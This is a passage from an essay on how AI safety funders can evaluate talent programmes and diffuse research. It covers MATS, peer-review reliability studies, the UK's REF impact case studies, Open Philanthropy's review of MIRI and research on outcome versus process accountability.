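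These are good reasons not to choose a whole cohort by lottery. As the auditor pointed out, they apply much less to the study the auditor proposed, because it looks back at decisions that mentors have already made. Nobody would have to accept an unwanted fellow, and no cohort would be weaker. Nobody would have to wait 18 months either, since by December 2026 that much time had passed for everyone who applied before June 2025. Some results also appear sooner. MATS followed up one group in 2024 and reported that 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

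Kidd also did not expect a large benefit from knowing the answer, though he thought it might help MATS staff choose more useful work or help donors compare fellowships with other projects. He is right that a study is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. Suppose it costs $200,000 and has a one in ten chance of showing donors how to spend their next $70 million 5 per cent better. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.05 × $70 million, or $350,000. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected gain is $175,000, which is less than the study costs. The case for the study is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming, and it gets stronger as more money goes into talent programmes.

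The commenter who proposed random selection pointed out that a programme could analyse its old records privately and publish the result only if it was good. A dated public plan would make that harder, as it does for forecasts. The programme could also have applicants' careers judged by someone who does not know which of them got in.

Programmes can also select some participants at random while keeping control over admissions. When a place becomes free and a mentor sees no difference between two people on the waiting list, the mentor could toss a coin. This would produce only a few comparisons a year, but they would be the fairest available.

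An easier option for courses that run repeatedly is to admit everyone who qualifies and draw lots for who goes first. Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) reports a trial of this kind on a training course for British civil servants. Those waiting serve as the comparison group until their turn comes, so the method suits quick results, such as whether participants learned anything or applied for jobs, but not following careers over several years.

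Evaluators have used credible methods to study training for other fast-moving fields. *Bridging Skills and Employment*, a review from the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 26 such evaluations of programmes including digital skills bootcamps and online courses, 15 of which appeared in 2024 or later. The review still calls the evidence limited, but AI safety programmes have not published any evaluations of this kind.

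Kidd supports independent evaluation in principle, but another commenter told programmes to stop worrying about whether they work, arguing that they do work and certainly aren't hurting anyone. That is an overcorrection, and the surveys contradict the claim that programmes hurt no one. One MATS alumnus called the experience slightly negative overall and said it had slowed their involvement in the field. Three Future Academy fellows found an organiser too pushy and became less willing to engage with effective altruism. Such cases seem uncommon, but the programmes learned of them only because they surveyed participants.

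### When a few people matter most

A harder objection is that most of a programme's value may come from one or two exceptional people. A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism suggested one person might account for half the impact of a cohort of 60. The ML4Good worker said its bootcamps are mostly for the three best participants out of 15 or so, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A regression discontinuity study would compare the 15th candidate with the 16th, so it would not measure the bootcamp's effect on those three.

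The auditor replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so even if they achieve a great deal after the programme, little of it may be because of the programme. On this view, the programme may have the biggest effect on applicants near the admissions cutoff.

Which side is right depends on what the fellowship does for its best people. Suppose one member of a cohort of 60 will do 59 units of good if they enter the field, and the other 59 members will do 1 unit each. If the fellowship raises the ordinary members' chances of entering by 12 percentage points, it gains about 7 units from them. If it raises the exceptional person's chances by only 2 points, because they would almost certainly have entered anyway, it gains about 1 unit from that person, and the auditor's argument holds.

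But the fellowship might also make someone who was going to enter the field anyway better at the work. If it made that person 10 per cent more productive, it would gain about 6 units, nearly as much as from everybody else. Kidd's description of MATS fits this possibility. He says that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it picks the strongest applicants and gives them a mentor, computing power and colleagues. He adds that the best of them would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as an immediate job. That suggests MATS was their best option at the time, but it does not show how much worse the next best would have been.

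Comparing applicants at the admission line cannot measure a programme's effect on exceptional people, and they are too rare for an average to be very informative about them. A programme can still collect evidence about each one. On the day it makes an offer, it could ask every successful applicant what they will do if they decline, and record any other offers they have. If one of them later founds an important organisation and their answer was "stay in my current job outside AI", the programme has a strong claim to have made a difference. But if they already had a co-founder and a promise of funding, it should claim at most that the organisation started a few months sooner.

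## Expert review and work that outsiders cannot judge

A comparison group can show that a fellowship put more people into AI safety, but not whether they went on to do good research. To find that out, a donor has to ask people who understand the research.

### What experts can add

A mathematician reading a new proof can often tell whether it solves the hard part of a problem or avoids it, without being able to turn that skill into a checklist. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. A legislative aide has other knowledge that no count would capture. The aide may remember that a think tank's briefing arrived a week after the committee had decided, so it can't have changed the decision, however closely the two agree.

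The mathematician doesn't know what officials read, and the aide may be unable to tell a sound safety argument from a persuasive but unsound one. If a donor asks either of them whether a project is "impressive", the answer will mix the project's quality with its influence.

Evidence from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, suggests that judging quality and predicting influence are different skills. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted in 2014 with how often those papers were later cited. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying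 poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Citations are a proxy for influence, and correlations usually shrink when the sample includes only work that has passed the same test. But a donor choosing among several strong applicants is in the same position as someone ranking the accepted papers.

### How often reviewers agree

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that in 2021 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Each committee accepted about 22.7 per cent of the papers, so if both had chosen at random they would have disagreed on

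2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 35.1 per cent

The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2014 result was similar, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers. The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. This may be partly because the committees also considered which papers would interest a broad audience. Still, a hits-based funder needs reviewers to pick out a few exceptional projects, which is the judgment they make least reliably.

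More recent figures are similar. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The estimate for 2017 to 2025 was 20 to 25 per cent, with no clear trend. Huang's method underestimated the disagreement measured in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, so the true figure for ICLR may be higher.

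Grant reviewers may agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The study found no agreement among reviewers about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

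The test was hard because the NIH had eventually funded every application in it, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. The reviewers had to separate good work from excellent work. But a later experiment, in which 412 scientists assessed 48 NIH applications, also found low agreement, even though half of those applications had not been funded.

Not every funder has such poor results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications for European Union research fellowships and training. It isn't clear what the EU did differently. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the possible explanations they examined, including reviewers' experience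 and expertise, had small effects. At the ALMA telescope in Chile, where astronomers compete for observing time, reviewers' career stage changed their rate of agreement by less than one percentage point (*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, 2026). A funder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem just by choosing more senior reviewers.

Some disagreement is useful, because reviewers who know different things should notice different faults. But *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, quotes an earlier literature review that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

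### Judging AI safety proposals and people

AI safety researchers also disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten of them to score 135 AI-written research proposals. When two researchers independently compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Baig and colleagues compared each person's new preferences with those of people in a different pair, so that partners who had merely persuaded each other would not inflate the agreement rate. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements about which a researcher was very confident, though there were only 65 such comparisons. Across all judgements it was 49 per cent, so discussion alone did not help.

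Baig and colleagues also examined why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can correct both problems. In 21 per cent they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which a funder could reduce by stating the weights. The most common named cause, at 23 per cent, was different expectations about matters such as how future AI systems will behave, which a panel cannot settle in one meeting.

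Judging people is also difficult. The audit of talent programmes cited an anonymous senior AI safety researcher's ratings of 60 junior people, all of whom the researcher had met before 2021. The researcher later guessed how promising each had seemed then, and rated how promising they seemed now, often after searching online for what they had done since. The ratings changed by an average of 0.05 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

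Most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, so a change of more than a point was large. The two people who now seemed most promising had seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average" when the researcher met them.

The audit used these figures to argue that the order of applicants near an admission cutoff is close to random. They are weak evidence for this, because the researcher was recalling first meetings and had no application scores. Both sets of ratings were also made after the careers were under way, so hindsight may make the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

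### How British universities document influence

The largest attempt to grade stories of influence is the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which assesses university research and guides how about £2 billion of public money is distributed each year. Since 2014 it has also assessed the effects of research outside universities, such as those on public policy, health or culture. These effects made up a quarter of the overall result in 2021, when universities submitted 6,781 impact case studies.

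Each was a five-page document on a standard form. The university had to describe the research and its effect, explain how one led to the other, and list up to ten sources that could confirm this account. The research had to be of reasonable quality and come from the university making the claim. It could date from as early as 2000, but the effect had to fall between August 2013 and December 2020. These dates suit diffuse work, because a paper could take well over a decade to change anything and still count.

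Panels of academics and people who use research, such as officials and charity staff, graded each case on reach and significance. They relied mainly on the written case study, while REF staff audited the evidence behind a sample of cases. About half of the impact received the top grade. The research only had to make a "distinct and material contribution", so two universities could both claim credit for the same law, and neither had to show that the law would have failed without its research.

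Universities chose which cases to submit, so the panels never saw the research that had influenced nobody. In 2014 the number of cases a department needed depended on how many researchers it entered, and some departments left researchers out to avoid writing another case. Universities also paid professional writers to improve their cases. The research institute RAND Europe estimated that the 2014 impact exercise cost £55 million, or nearly £8,000 per case. In 2023 the funding bodies announced that for the next round, in 2029, they would drop the minimum quality standard for the research and let the smallest departments submit one case instead of two.

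AI safety funders could copy the standard form and the list of people who can confirm the story, but they should not let applicants choose all the cases. If a think tank has run 30 projects, the funder could pick three at random and ask for a page on each, so that the think tank could not describe only its two famous successes.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The best-documented expert review in AI safety concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began work on advanced AI in 2000, when hardly anyone else was worried about it. By 2016 its main research programme, Agent Foundations, was highly mathematical. Its researchers studied, for example, how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The work belonged to no established academic field, and Open Philanthropy found it hard to identify people clearly qualified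 to judge it.

MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisors to review them: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's plans, and the staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss their findings.

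Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two groups different questions. An email from him appears in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016), a reply by MIRI's director. He asked the outside academics how sound, new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to understanding of their subject. He asked the advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's own programme, and whether more work like this would reduce the danger from AI. A mathematician could answer the academics' questions without holding any view about AI catastrophe.

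Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial to making AI safe. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

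Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors, and Open Philanthropy thought he might understand something the others had missed. It saw a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000.

That grant was partly a reward for influence. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with helping define the problem of giving AI the right values and with inspiring other researchers. It also suspected that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It had no outside reviewers for these claims, but its own early conversations with MIRI had helped draw it into AI safety. Its staff could therefore attest to MIRI's influence on them, but had less reason to be neutral about whether that influence was good.

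In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding had very positively reviewed one of MIRI's results, "logical induction". Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it now thought there was a more solid case that MIRI's research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

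### MIRI's reply to its reviewers

Before the reviews, Soares warned that outsiders were unlikely to be impressed whether or not MIRI had made progress. The warning could be an excuse, but Soares also sent Beckstead probabilities. Soares put the chance that external reviewers would answer "good" at 20 and 8 per cent for two of the papers, and at more than 40 per cent for another, which Open Philanthropy left out of the review.

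Suppose a donor thinks there is a 0.50 probability that MIRI is making real progress. If it is, a given outsider will praise a paper with probability 0.20, as Soares estimated for one of them. If it isn't, let that probability be 0.02. After an unenthusiastic review, the donor's probability falls only to

(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.98) ≈ 0.45

After an enthusiastic one, it rises to

(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

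On these numbers, Open Philanthropy was right to give one excited expert more weight than several bored ones. But the second calculation assumes that Open Philanthropy chose the expert in advance. If 20 experts looked at worthless work, the chance that at least one would love it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Open Philanthropy said it had previously found nobody so well qualified who was comparably excited, which suggests it had consulted several people. Saying how many would have helped other donors interpret the praise.

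Some of MIRI's replies were easy to check. One reviewer asked why a paper had ignored a standard forecasting algorithm, and Soares pointed to the part of the paper that constructs a case where the algorithm fails. Any competent mathematician could confirm this, so the outside reviewer seems to have missed the point. Soares also accepted several criticisms, including that one algorithm added little to existing knowledge.

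Other replies were harder for outsiders to evaluate. Soares said that choosing which problems to pursue was a matter of mathematical intuition, which is very hard to pass on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote before the reviews that the most useful ideas would probably look so simple that a reviewer would think "I could have thought of that". He took difficult-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he is right, reviewers who find the work hard or too easy have given no evidence against it.

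Yudkowsky suggested that another sign of progress would be future graduate students recognising dangers they would otherwise have walked into. A donor could test this by asking students who had read MIRI's work, and similar students who had not, to find the flaw in a simple plan for an AI with an off switch.

### Insiders and outsiders

Donors to work like MIRI's have difficulty finding reviewers who are both informed and independent. Insiders understand the work, but they often share its assumptions and may be friends with the people who produced it. Outsiders are more independent, but they may judge an unfamiliar problem by the standards of a familiar one.

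Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes AI safety as a close-knit field. Many insiders share the same few funders, live in the same few cities, and date or work with one another. They often publish on their own forums because journals and conferences are slow. To join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, even people who work on the subject professionally have to win the trust of existing members. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes partly from inside the field.

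Outsiders have noticed real faults in AI safety research. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and reinvent existing methods. Other critics compare research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. But some of the outsiders' suspicion was prejudice. Until recently, most academics dismissed AI safety as a fringe concern, and a reviewer who did so would have rejected work regardless of its quality.

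Consulting more insiders does not solve the problem if they all make the same mistake. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a research programme is useful, a 0.40 probability that it is useless for reasons insiders would notice, and a 0.30 probability that it is useless because it rests on a false assumption that all insiders share. Each insider approves useful work with probability 0.90 and noticeably useless work with probability 0.10. Each also approves work that rests on the shared false assumption with probability 0.90, because it looks useful to them.

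An outsider, who understands the work less well, has a 60% chance of approving it if it is useful and a 30% chance if it rests on the mistake.

| Reviews | Donor's probability that the work is useful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| One insider approves | 0.47 |
| Five insiders approve | 0.50 |
| Fifty insiders approve | 0.50 |
| Five insiders and one outsider approve | 0.67 |
| Five insiders approve and one outsider does not | 0.36 |

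The insiders are useful at first because they rule out work with obvious faults. After that, even a fairly inaccurate outsider tells the donor more than another 45 insiders would. The outsider helps only because they are more likely to approve the work if it is useful. An outsider who rejects everything about AI catastrophe would leave the donor's estimate at 0.50.

### Reviews that funders keep private

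The audit of talent programmes led to an argument about whether a funder's private review can replace a public one. Ryan Kidd of MATS said an independent analysis would not necessarily be better than Coefficient Giving's unpublished one. He argued that Coefficient Giving employs most of the top AI safety grantmakers and that evaluating a programme requires detailed technical knowledge. Experts still disagree, for example, about whether RLHF has been good or bad for safety.

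A critic replied that choosing the best available grant is a different job from measuring what a programme achieved. GiveWell, for instance, decides which health programmes deserve money but relies on specialists to measure their effects. Another commenter thought few people in AI safety had any training in such measurement. Kidd then agreed that an independent study by a capable team would be better, though he expected such a team to be hard to hire. He said he would fund an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell if that were not an obvious conflict of interest.

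Kidd is right that an evaluator who knows nothing about AI safety could easily measure the wrong thing. But other donors can't learn much from a private review, even if the funder then makes a grant. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, anyone who had seen only the grant might have assumed that the reviewers liked the research. Donors knew otherwise because Open Philanthropy published its reservations, and in 2017 it said that it was still sceptical.

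Funders have reasons to keep reviews private. Reviewers may be less frank about people they will meet again if their reviews will be published, and one of Open Philanthropy's four advisors did not give permission to publish even an anonymous version of their reviews. A funder can still publish the questions it asked, the spread of scores and the main objections. It could also let an outside evaluator read the confidential file and publish an opinion of it, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

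### Designing a better review

A funder reviewing a programme like Agent Foundations today could appoint two people who share the programme's assumptions, two experts from neighbouring fields and one informed critic, who should be able to name a result that would change their mind. A separate group would assess the programme's influence. This group would include people the programme claims to have influenced and people who competed with it for their attention.

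The funder should write down the criteria before anyone reads the papers, with separate scores for correctness, originality and relevance to AI risk. Reviewers give different scores for the same weaknesses, so each score needs an example. A 3 for originality, for instance, could mean a result that a good doctoral student might publish. The funder could also mix in two papers by other groups, with the authors' names removed. If a reviewer gives all the papers low scores, those scores reflect the reviewer's standards more than the programme's quality.

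Hiding researchers' names from reviewers will often fail in a field this small, since reviewers may recognise the style or the problem. Hiding reviewers' scores from one another is easier. Each reviewer should score the work alone and state their confidence, and the programme's staff should then have a chance to correct factual mistakes. Reviewers can revise their scores after a discussion, but the funder should keep both sets. If the scores converge, reviewers may have corrected misreadings or deferred to the most senior person present, and their written reasons can help show which.

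The people assessing influence need different questions. An interviewer could first ask officials which groups changed a particular decision, then read them a list of organisations that includes an invented one. An official who says the invented group influenced them is probably also crediting the real groups out of politeness.

A large funder could also copy NeurIPS and send a tenth of its applications to two separate panels. If the panels disagree almost as often as they would by chance, the funder should stop treating small differences in score as meaningful. Using two panels would be excessive for a $20,000 grant, for which two short reviews by people with different assumptions might be enough.

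When reviewers disagree, the funder should publish the minority's reasons as well as the average score. A project scored 1 and 9 has the same average as one scored 5 and 5, but a donor willing to take risks may want to support only the first. Dissenters should also say what they expect to happen if they are right. A supporter of Agent Foundations might predict that, within five years, engineers at an AI company will use one of its results to find a fault in a real system. A sceptic might predict that only people already working on the programme will use its results.

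## How funders can act on claims they cannot verify

A funder may have to decide on a grant without knowing whether the project has changed anything, even with a theory of change, dated forecasts, a comparison group and reviews from people who disagree.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A funder can mistakenly support a project that achieves nothing but describes its lack of results as diffuse impact, or refuse a project whose influence is real but hard to see. In their experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester similarly distinguish persisting with failing projects from abandoning promising ones too early.

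A company that sticks with a bad product eventually sees the losses, though it may never learn what an abandoned product would have earned. A funder of diffuse work may not find out for years that it has kept supporting ineffective work or dropped effective work, so it should decide beforehand which mistake it would rather risk.

Suppose 100 projects claim diffuse impact and 20 have it. The other 80 are empty, and each project wants $100,000. A safeguard, such as a check on the early steps of a theory of change, passes 70 per cent of the real projects and 20 per cent of the empty ones. That lets through 14 real projects and 16 empty ones, so 14 of the 30 grants, or 47 per cent, go to real projects. The funder could also use two safeguards of this quality, in two different ways:

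| Rule | Real projects funded | Empty projects funded | Share of grants going to real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Require one safeguard | 14 | 16 | 47% |
| Require one safeguard that half of the empty projects have learned to pass | 14 | 40 | 26% |
| Require both of two independent safeguards | 9.8 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Require at least one of two independent safeguards | 18.2 | 28.8 | 39% |

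If half of the empty projects can pass by imitating real ones, the safeguard is hardly better than accepting everyone, and it still rejects six real projects. Requiring two safeguards gives the highest share of real projects among those accepted, but it rejects just over half of the real projects.

The best rule depends on how much a real project is worth. Funding projects that pass either safeguard, rather than only those that pass both, adds 8.4 real projects and 25.6 empty ones. These 34 extra grants are worthwhile if a real project is worth more than about four times its grant. Accepting every claim adds only another 1.8 real projects for 53 more grants, so a real project would have to be worth about 29 times its grant. A hits-based funder, which expects its successes to be worth many times their grants, should therefore usually fund projects that pass either safeguard.

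That assumes the funder can afford all the grants. A funder with money for only 13 grants would fund about ten real projects by requiring both safeguards, but only five by choosing at random among projects that had passed at least one. Rejecting real projects is the worse mistake when a funder has more money than good projects to fund, while funding projects with no real impact is worse when money is short.

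If each empty project does $100,000 of damage on top of its cost, for example by misleading officials, a success has to be worth about seven times its grant, instead of four, to justify the more lenient rule.

The model is very simplified, since real projects differ in value and nobody knows how many of the 100 are real. If only five were, a single safeguard would pass 3.5 real projects and 19 empty ones, so 16 per cent of the grants would go to real projects.

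The most doubtful assumption is independence, which means that passing one safeguard makes a real project no more likely to pass the other, and likewise for an empty project. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the real projects that pass one safeguard also pass the other, as do 60 per cent of the empty ones. Requiring both then lets through 11.2 real projects and 9.6 empty ones, so the share of passing projects that are real falls from 75 to 54 per cent.

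If a funder asks for a written theory of change and then sends the same document to reviewers, good writing could easily sway both checks. Calling the officials whom the project claims to have influenced would be a more independent check.

### Answering for results or for decisions

After making a grant, a funder can hold people responsible for their results or for how they make their decisions. Psychologists call these outcome accountability and process accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when having to answer to someone reduces people's biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse.

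In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

An ordinary grant report has almost none of these features. The grantee writes it after making its decisions, for a funder whose opinions it knows well, to justify how it spent the money. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise what the people they answer to will find acceptable, even if other information is more accurate.

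Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites studies in which process accountability made people search more thoroughly for information, judge probabilities better and put less money into failing projects. The last finding, from Simonson and Staw (1992), looks fragile. Two close replications found no effect, even though the second used a stronger form of accountability and more participants. *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse* (Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt, 2023) also found no effect of either kind of accountability on loss aversion.

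Patil and colleagues had another reason to doubt the early results. Most experimenters did not tell participants what a good process looked like, so participants had to think hard about what a critic might say. Employees, however, usually know the official procedure and can simply follow it.

The largest test, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), lasted ten months. The researchers gave 1,850 people the same training and up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned people to be judged on their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both equally. The reasoning score combined ratings from other forecasters with credit for habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often.

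| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often their explanations led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Chang and colleagues found that forecasters held accountable for their results were the most accurate, and that their lead grew over time. Forecasters held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their forecasts in response gained no more accuracy than those who did so after reading the other groups' explanations. This should worry funders who choose projects by how well applicants explain themselves.

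Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including this one, and found no overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on simple tasks by nearly one standard deviation. But results varied greatly even among tasks of similar complexity, and no task scored above 3 on a complexity scale that went up to 9. The table of studies gives the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying mistake. These results are a weak guide to something as complicated as changing a norm.

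### Which kind suits diffuse work

The forecasters who were held accountable for results received accuracy scores about three times a month. A campaign to change how AI companies report failed tests might produce one clear result in five years, and luck may decide it. People also find it hard to ignore luck when they judge a decision. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), 692 people read about a man with heart trouble who had an operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision to operate at about 1.8 if they read that it succeeded and 0.7 if they read that it failed. Even people who said the outcome should not count rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded.

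Holding people accountable for outcomes can also encourage them to take risks with someone else's money. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments on another person's behalf. Those who expected to explain the likely outcome, rather than how they had decided, took more risks that would probably benefit themselves and cost the other person.

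Funders should therefore hold people doing diffuse work accountable mainly for their decisions, and for results that arrive quickly. A think tank that trains officials could explain why it chose those officials and what it changed after the first workshop. It could also be judged on whether the officials attended and whether its forecasts about their later decisions were accurate. In the tournament, forecasters held accountable for both decisions and results came close to the best group on accuracy and on persuasiveness. But Patil and colleagues warn that people with two goals may concentrate on one and neglect the other. This is a danger for the think tank if raising attendance is easier than improving the workshops.

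### How process accountability becomes paperwork

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) considers how to judge intelligence analysts. It describes a worry that process rules can turn into "Potemkin-village facades", which look rigorous but exist to deflect awkward questions from outside.

This could happen to a theory-of-change form within a few years. At first, founders debate each answer, and some discover that their plan makes no sense. Then applicants begin to share forms that won grants. Eventually a consultant or a language model can fill in a convincing form in minutes, and nobody looks at it again until the next application. The pass rate for empty projects could rise from 20 to 50 per cent in this way, even if nobody lies.

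A funder can make imitation harder by asking about decisions instead of documents. It could pick one month at random from the past year and ask what the team decided then, what alternatives it considered and what evidence would have changed its mind. It could also ask what the team has stopped doing because of something it learned. A team that has used its theory will have emails and meeting notes to show, which a team that wrote the theory only to get the grant would have to invent.

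Staff may resent such questions, and Patil and colleagues cite evidence that close monitoring can make people less creative and less trustworthy if it suggests their superiors distrust them. Friendlier wording may help, such as "help us to understand why you see things as you do" instead of "justify your views". Patil and colleagues also report that managers tend to prefer strict outcome accountability for people they distrust and gentler process accountability for people they trust. AI safety funders often know their applicants socially, so they should ask friends and strangers the same questions.

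Results are no safer from manipulation. Tetlock and Mellers mention managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, which cost the company money.

### Matching the evaluation to the grant

Funders could spend a fixed share of each grant on finding out what it achieved. At 2 per cent, a $20,000 grant would provide $400, enough for a few phone calls, and a $5 million grant would provide $100,000, enough for a proper study. AI safety donors do not always do this. According to the audit of talent programmes, Kairos raised $50 million on the basis of what Kairos itself called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. Two per cent of that sum would provide $1 million for evaluation.

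The objection is that a grant's size is a poor guide to how much a funder could learn from studying it. A large grant to rent offices needs little study, while studying a $20,000 grant for a new way of persuading legislators might show whether to spend millions on it. Small grants can also do serious harm. The funder could still spend 2 per cent of each grant on examining it by default, and more whenever the answer could change a bigger decision. For small grants, it could pool this money and examine one in ten at random. With $20,000 grants, that would provide $4,000 for each examination, enough to interview outsiders.

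Grantees should not have to pay for measuring their impact out of money meant for their work. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announces a grant to measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries. The fellowship's effects on those governments are about as diffuse as those of any AI safety work.

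### Common standards for reporting outcomes

In the same August 2026 account, Coefficient Giving says that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and that it is considering an internal project to "help set and share clearer standards". By June 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it had used almost the same words after an earlier funding call for groups that raise money for effective charities. It would be easier to hold Coefficient Giving to a promise to publish draft standards by a particular date.

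Both statements come from the team that funds giving and careers, so they do not commit its AI safety team to anything. But the giving and careers team has experience with evaluating impact, and Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists research on how to do it as one of the team's four areas of work. Open Philanthropy already used a common measure for fundraising groups, which adjusts the money a group raises for how much good it does and how much credit the group deserves. It estimated that its grantees brought in about $6 of adjusted donations for every dollar.

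AI safety has no unit like adjusted dollars, and imposing one would bring back metric bias. Funders could still ask every applicant for the same facts, such as when it chose its outcomes, how many people answered its survey, what similar people did without the programme, and what everything cost. Projects would remain free to choose their own goals. But projects without substance can learn from a standard form what to imitate, so funders would need to check some of the answers themselves.

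### Starting small and agreeing when to stop

Some safeguards work only once a project is running. In that case, a funder could give each of the 100 projects in the model $20,000, then pay the remaining $80,000 to each of the 30 that pass. That would cost $4.4 million instead of the $10 million needed to fund all 100 in full, and 14 of the 20 real projects would get their full grant. Coefficient Giving says its next call for careers organisations may include a small-grants track for new efforts.

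Small first grants suit some teams badly. An experienced official is unlikely to leave a secure job for six months' pay, and a team that has to reapply twice a year will spend much of its time on applications. Six months is also too short for most norms to change. The funder can help by saying at the start how much it will pay next and what the team must do to get it. That condition should be something the funder can check within six months, such as companies agreeing to try a reporting template.

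Longer grants need stopping conditions, which are results that will end the funding unless someone makes a new case for continuing it. Simonson and Staw found that people put less money into failing projects if they had set minimum targets beforehand. Making failure less threatening also helped, which is another reason to keep paying staff for a few months after a project closes.

The research behind this advice is weaker than it once seemed. Barry Staw's 1976 study helped establish that people who feel responsible for a bad decision invest more in it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which records attempts to replicate the study, lists one mixed result and one failed replication. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support. Stopping conditions are worth having even if the effect is small, because a condition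 with a set date makes it harder to explain away a failure.

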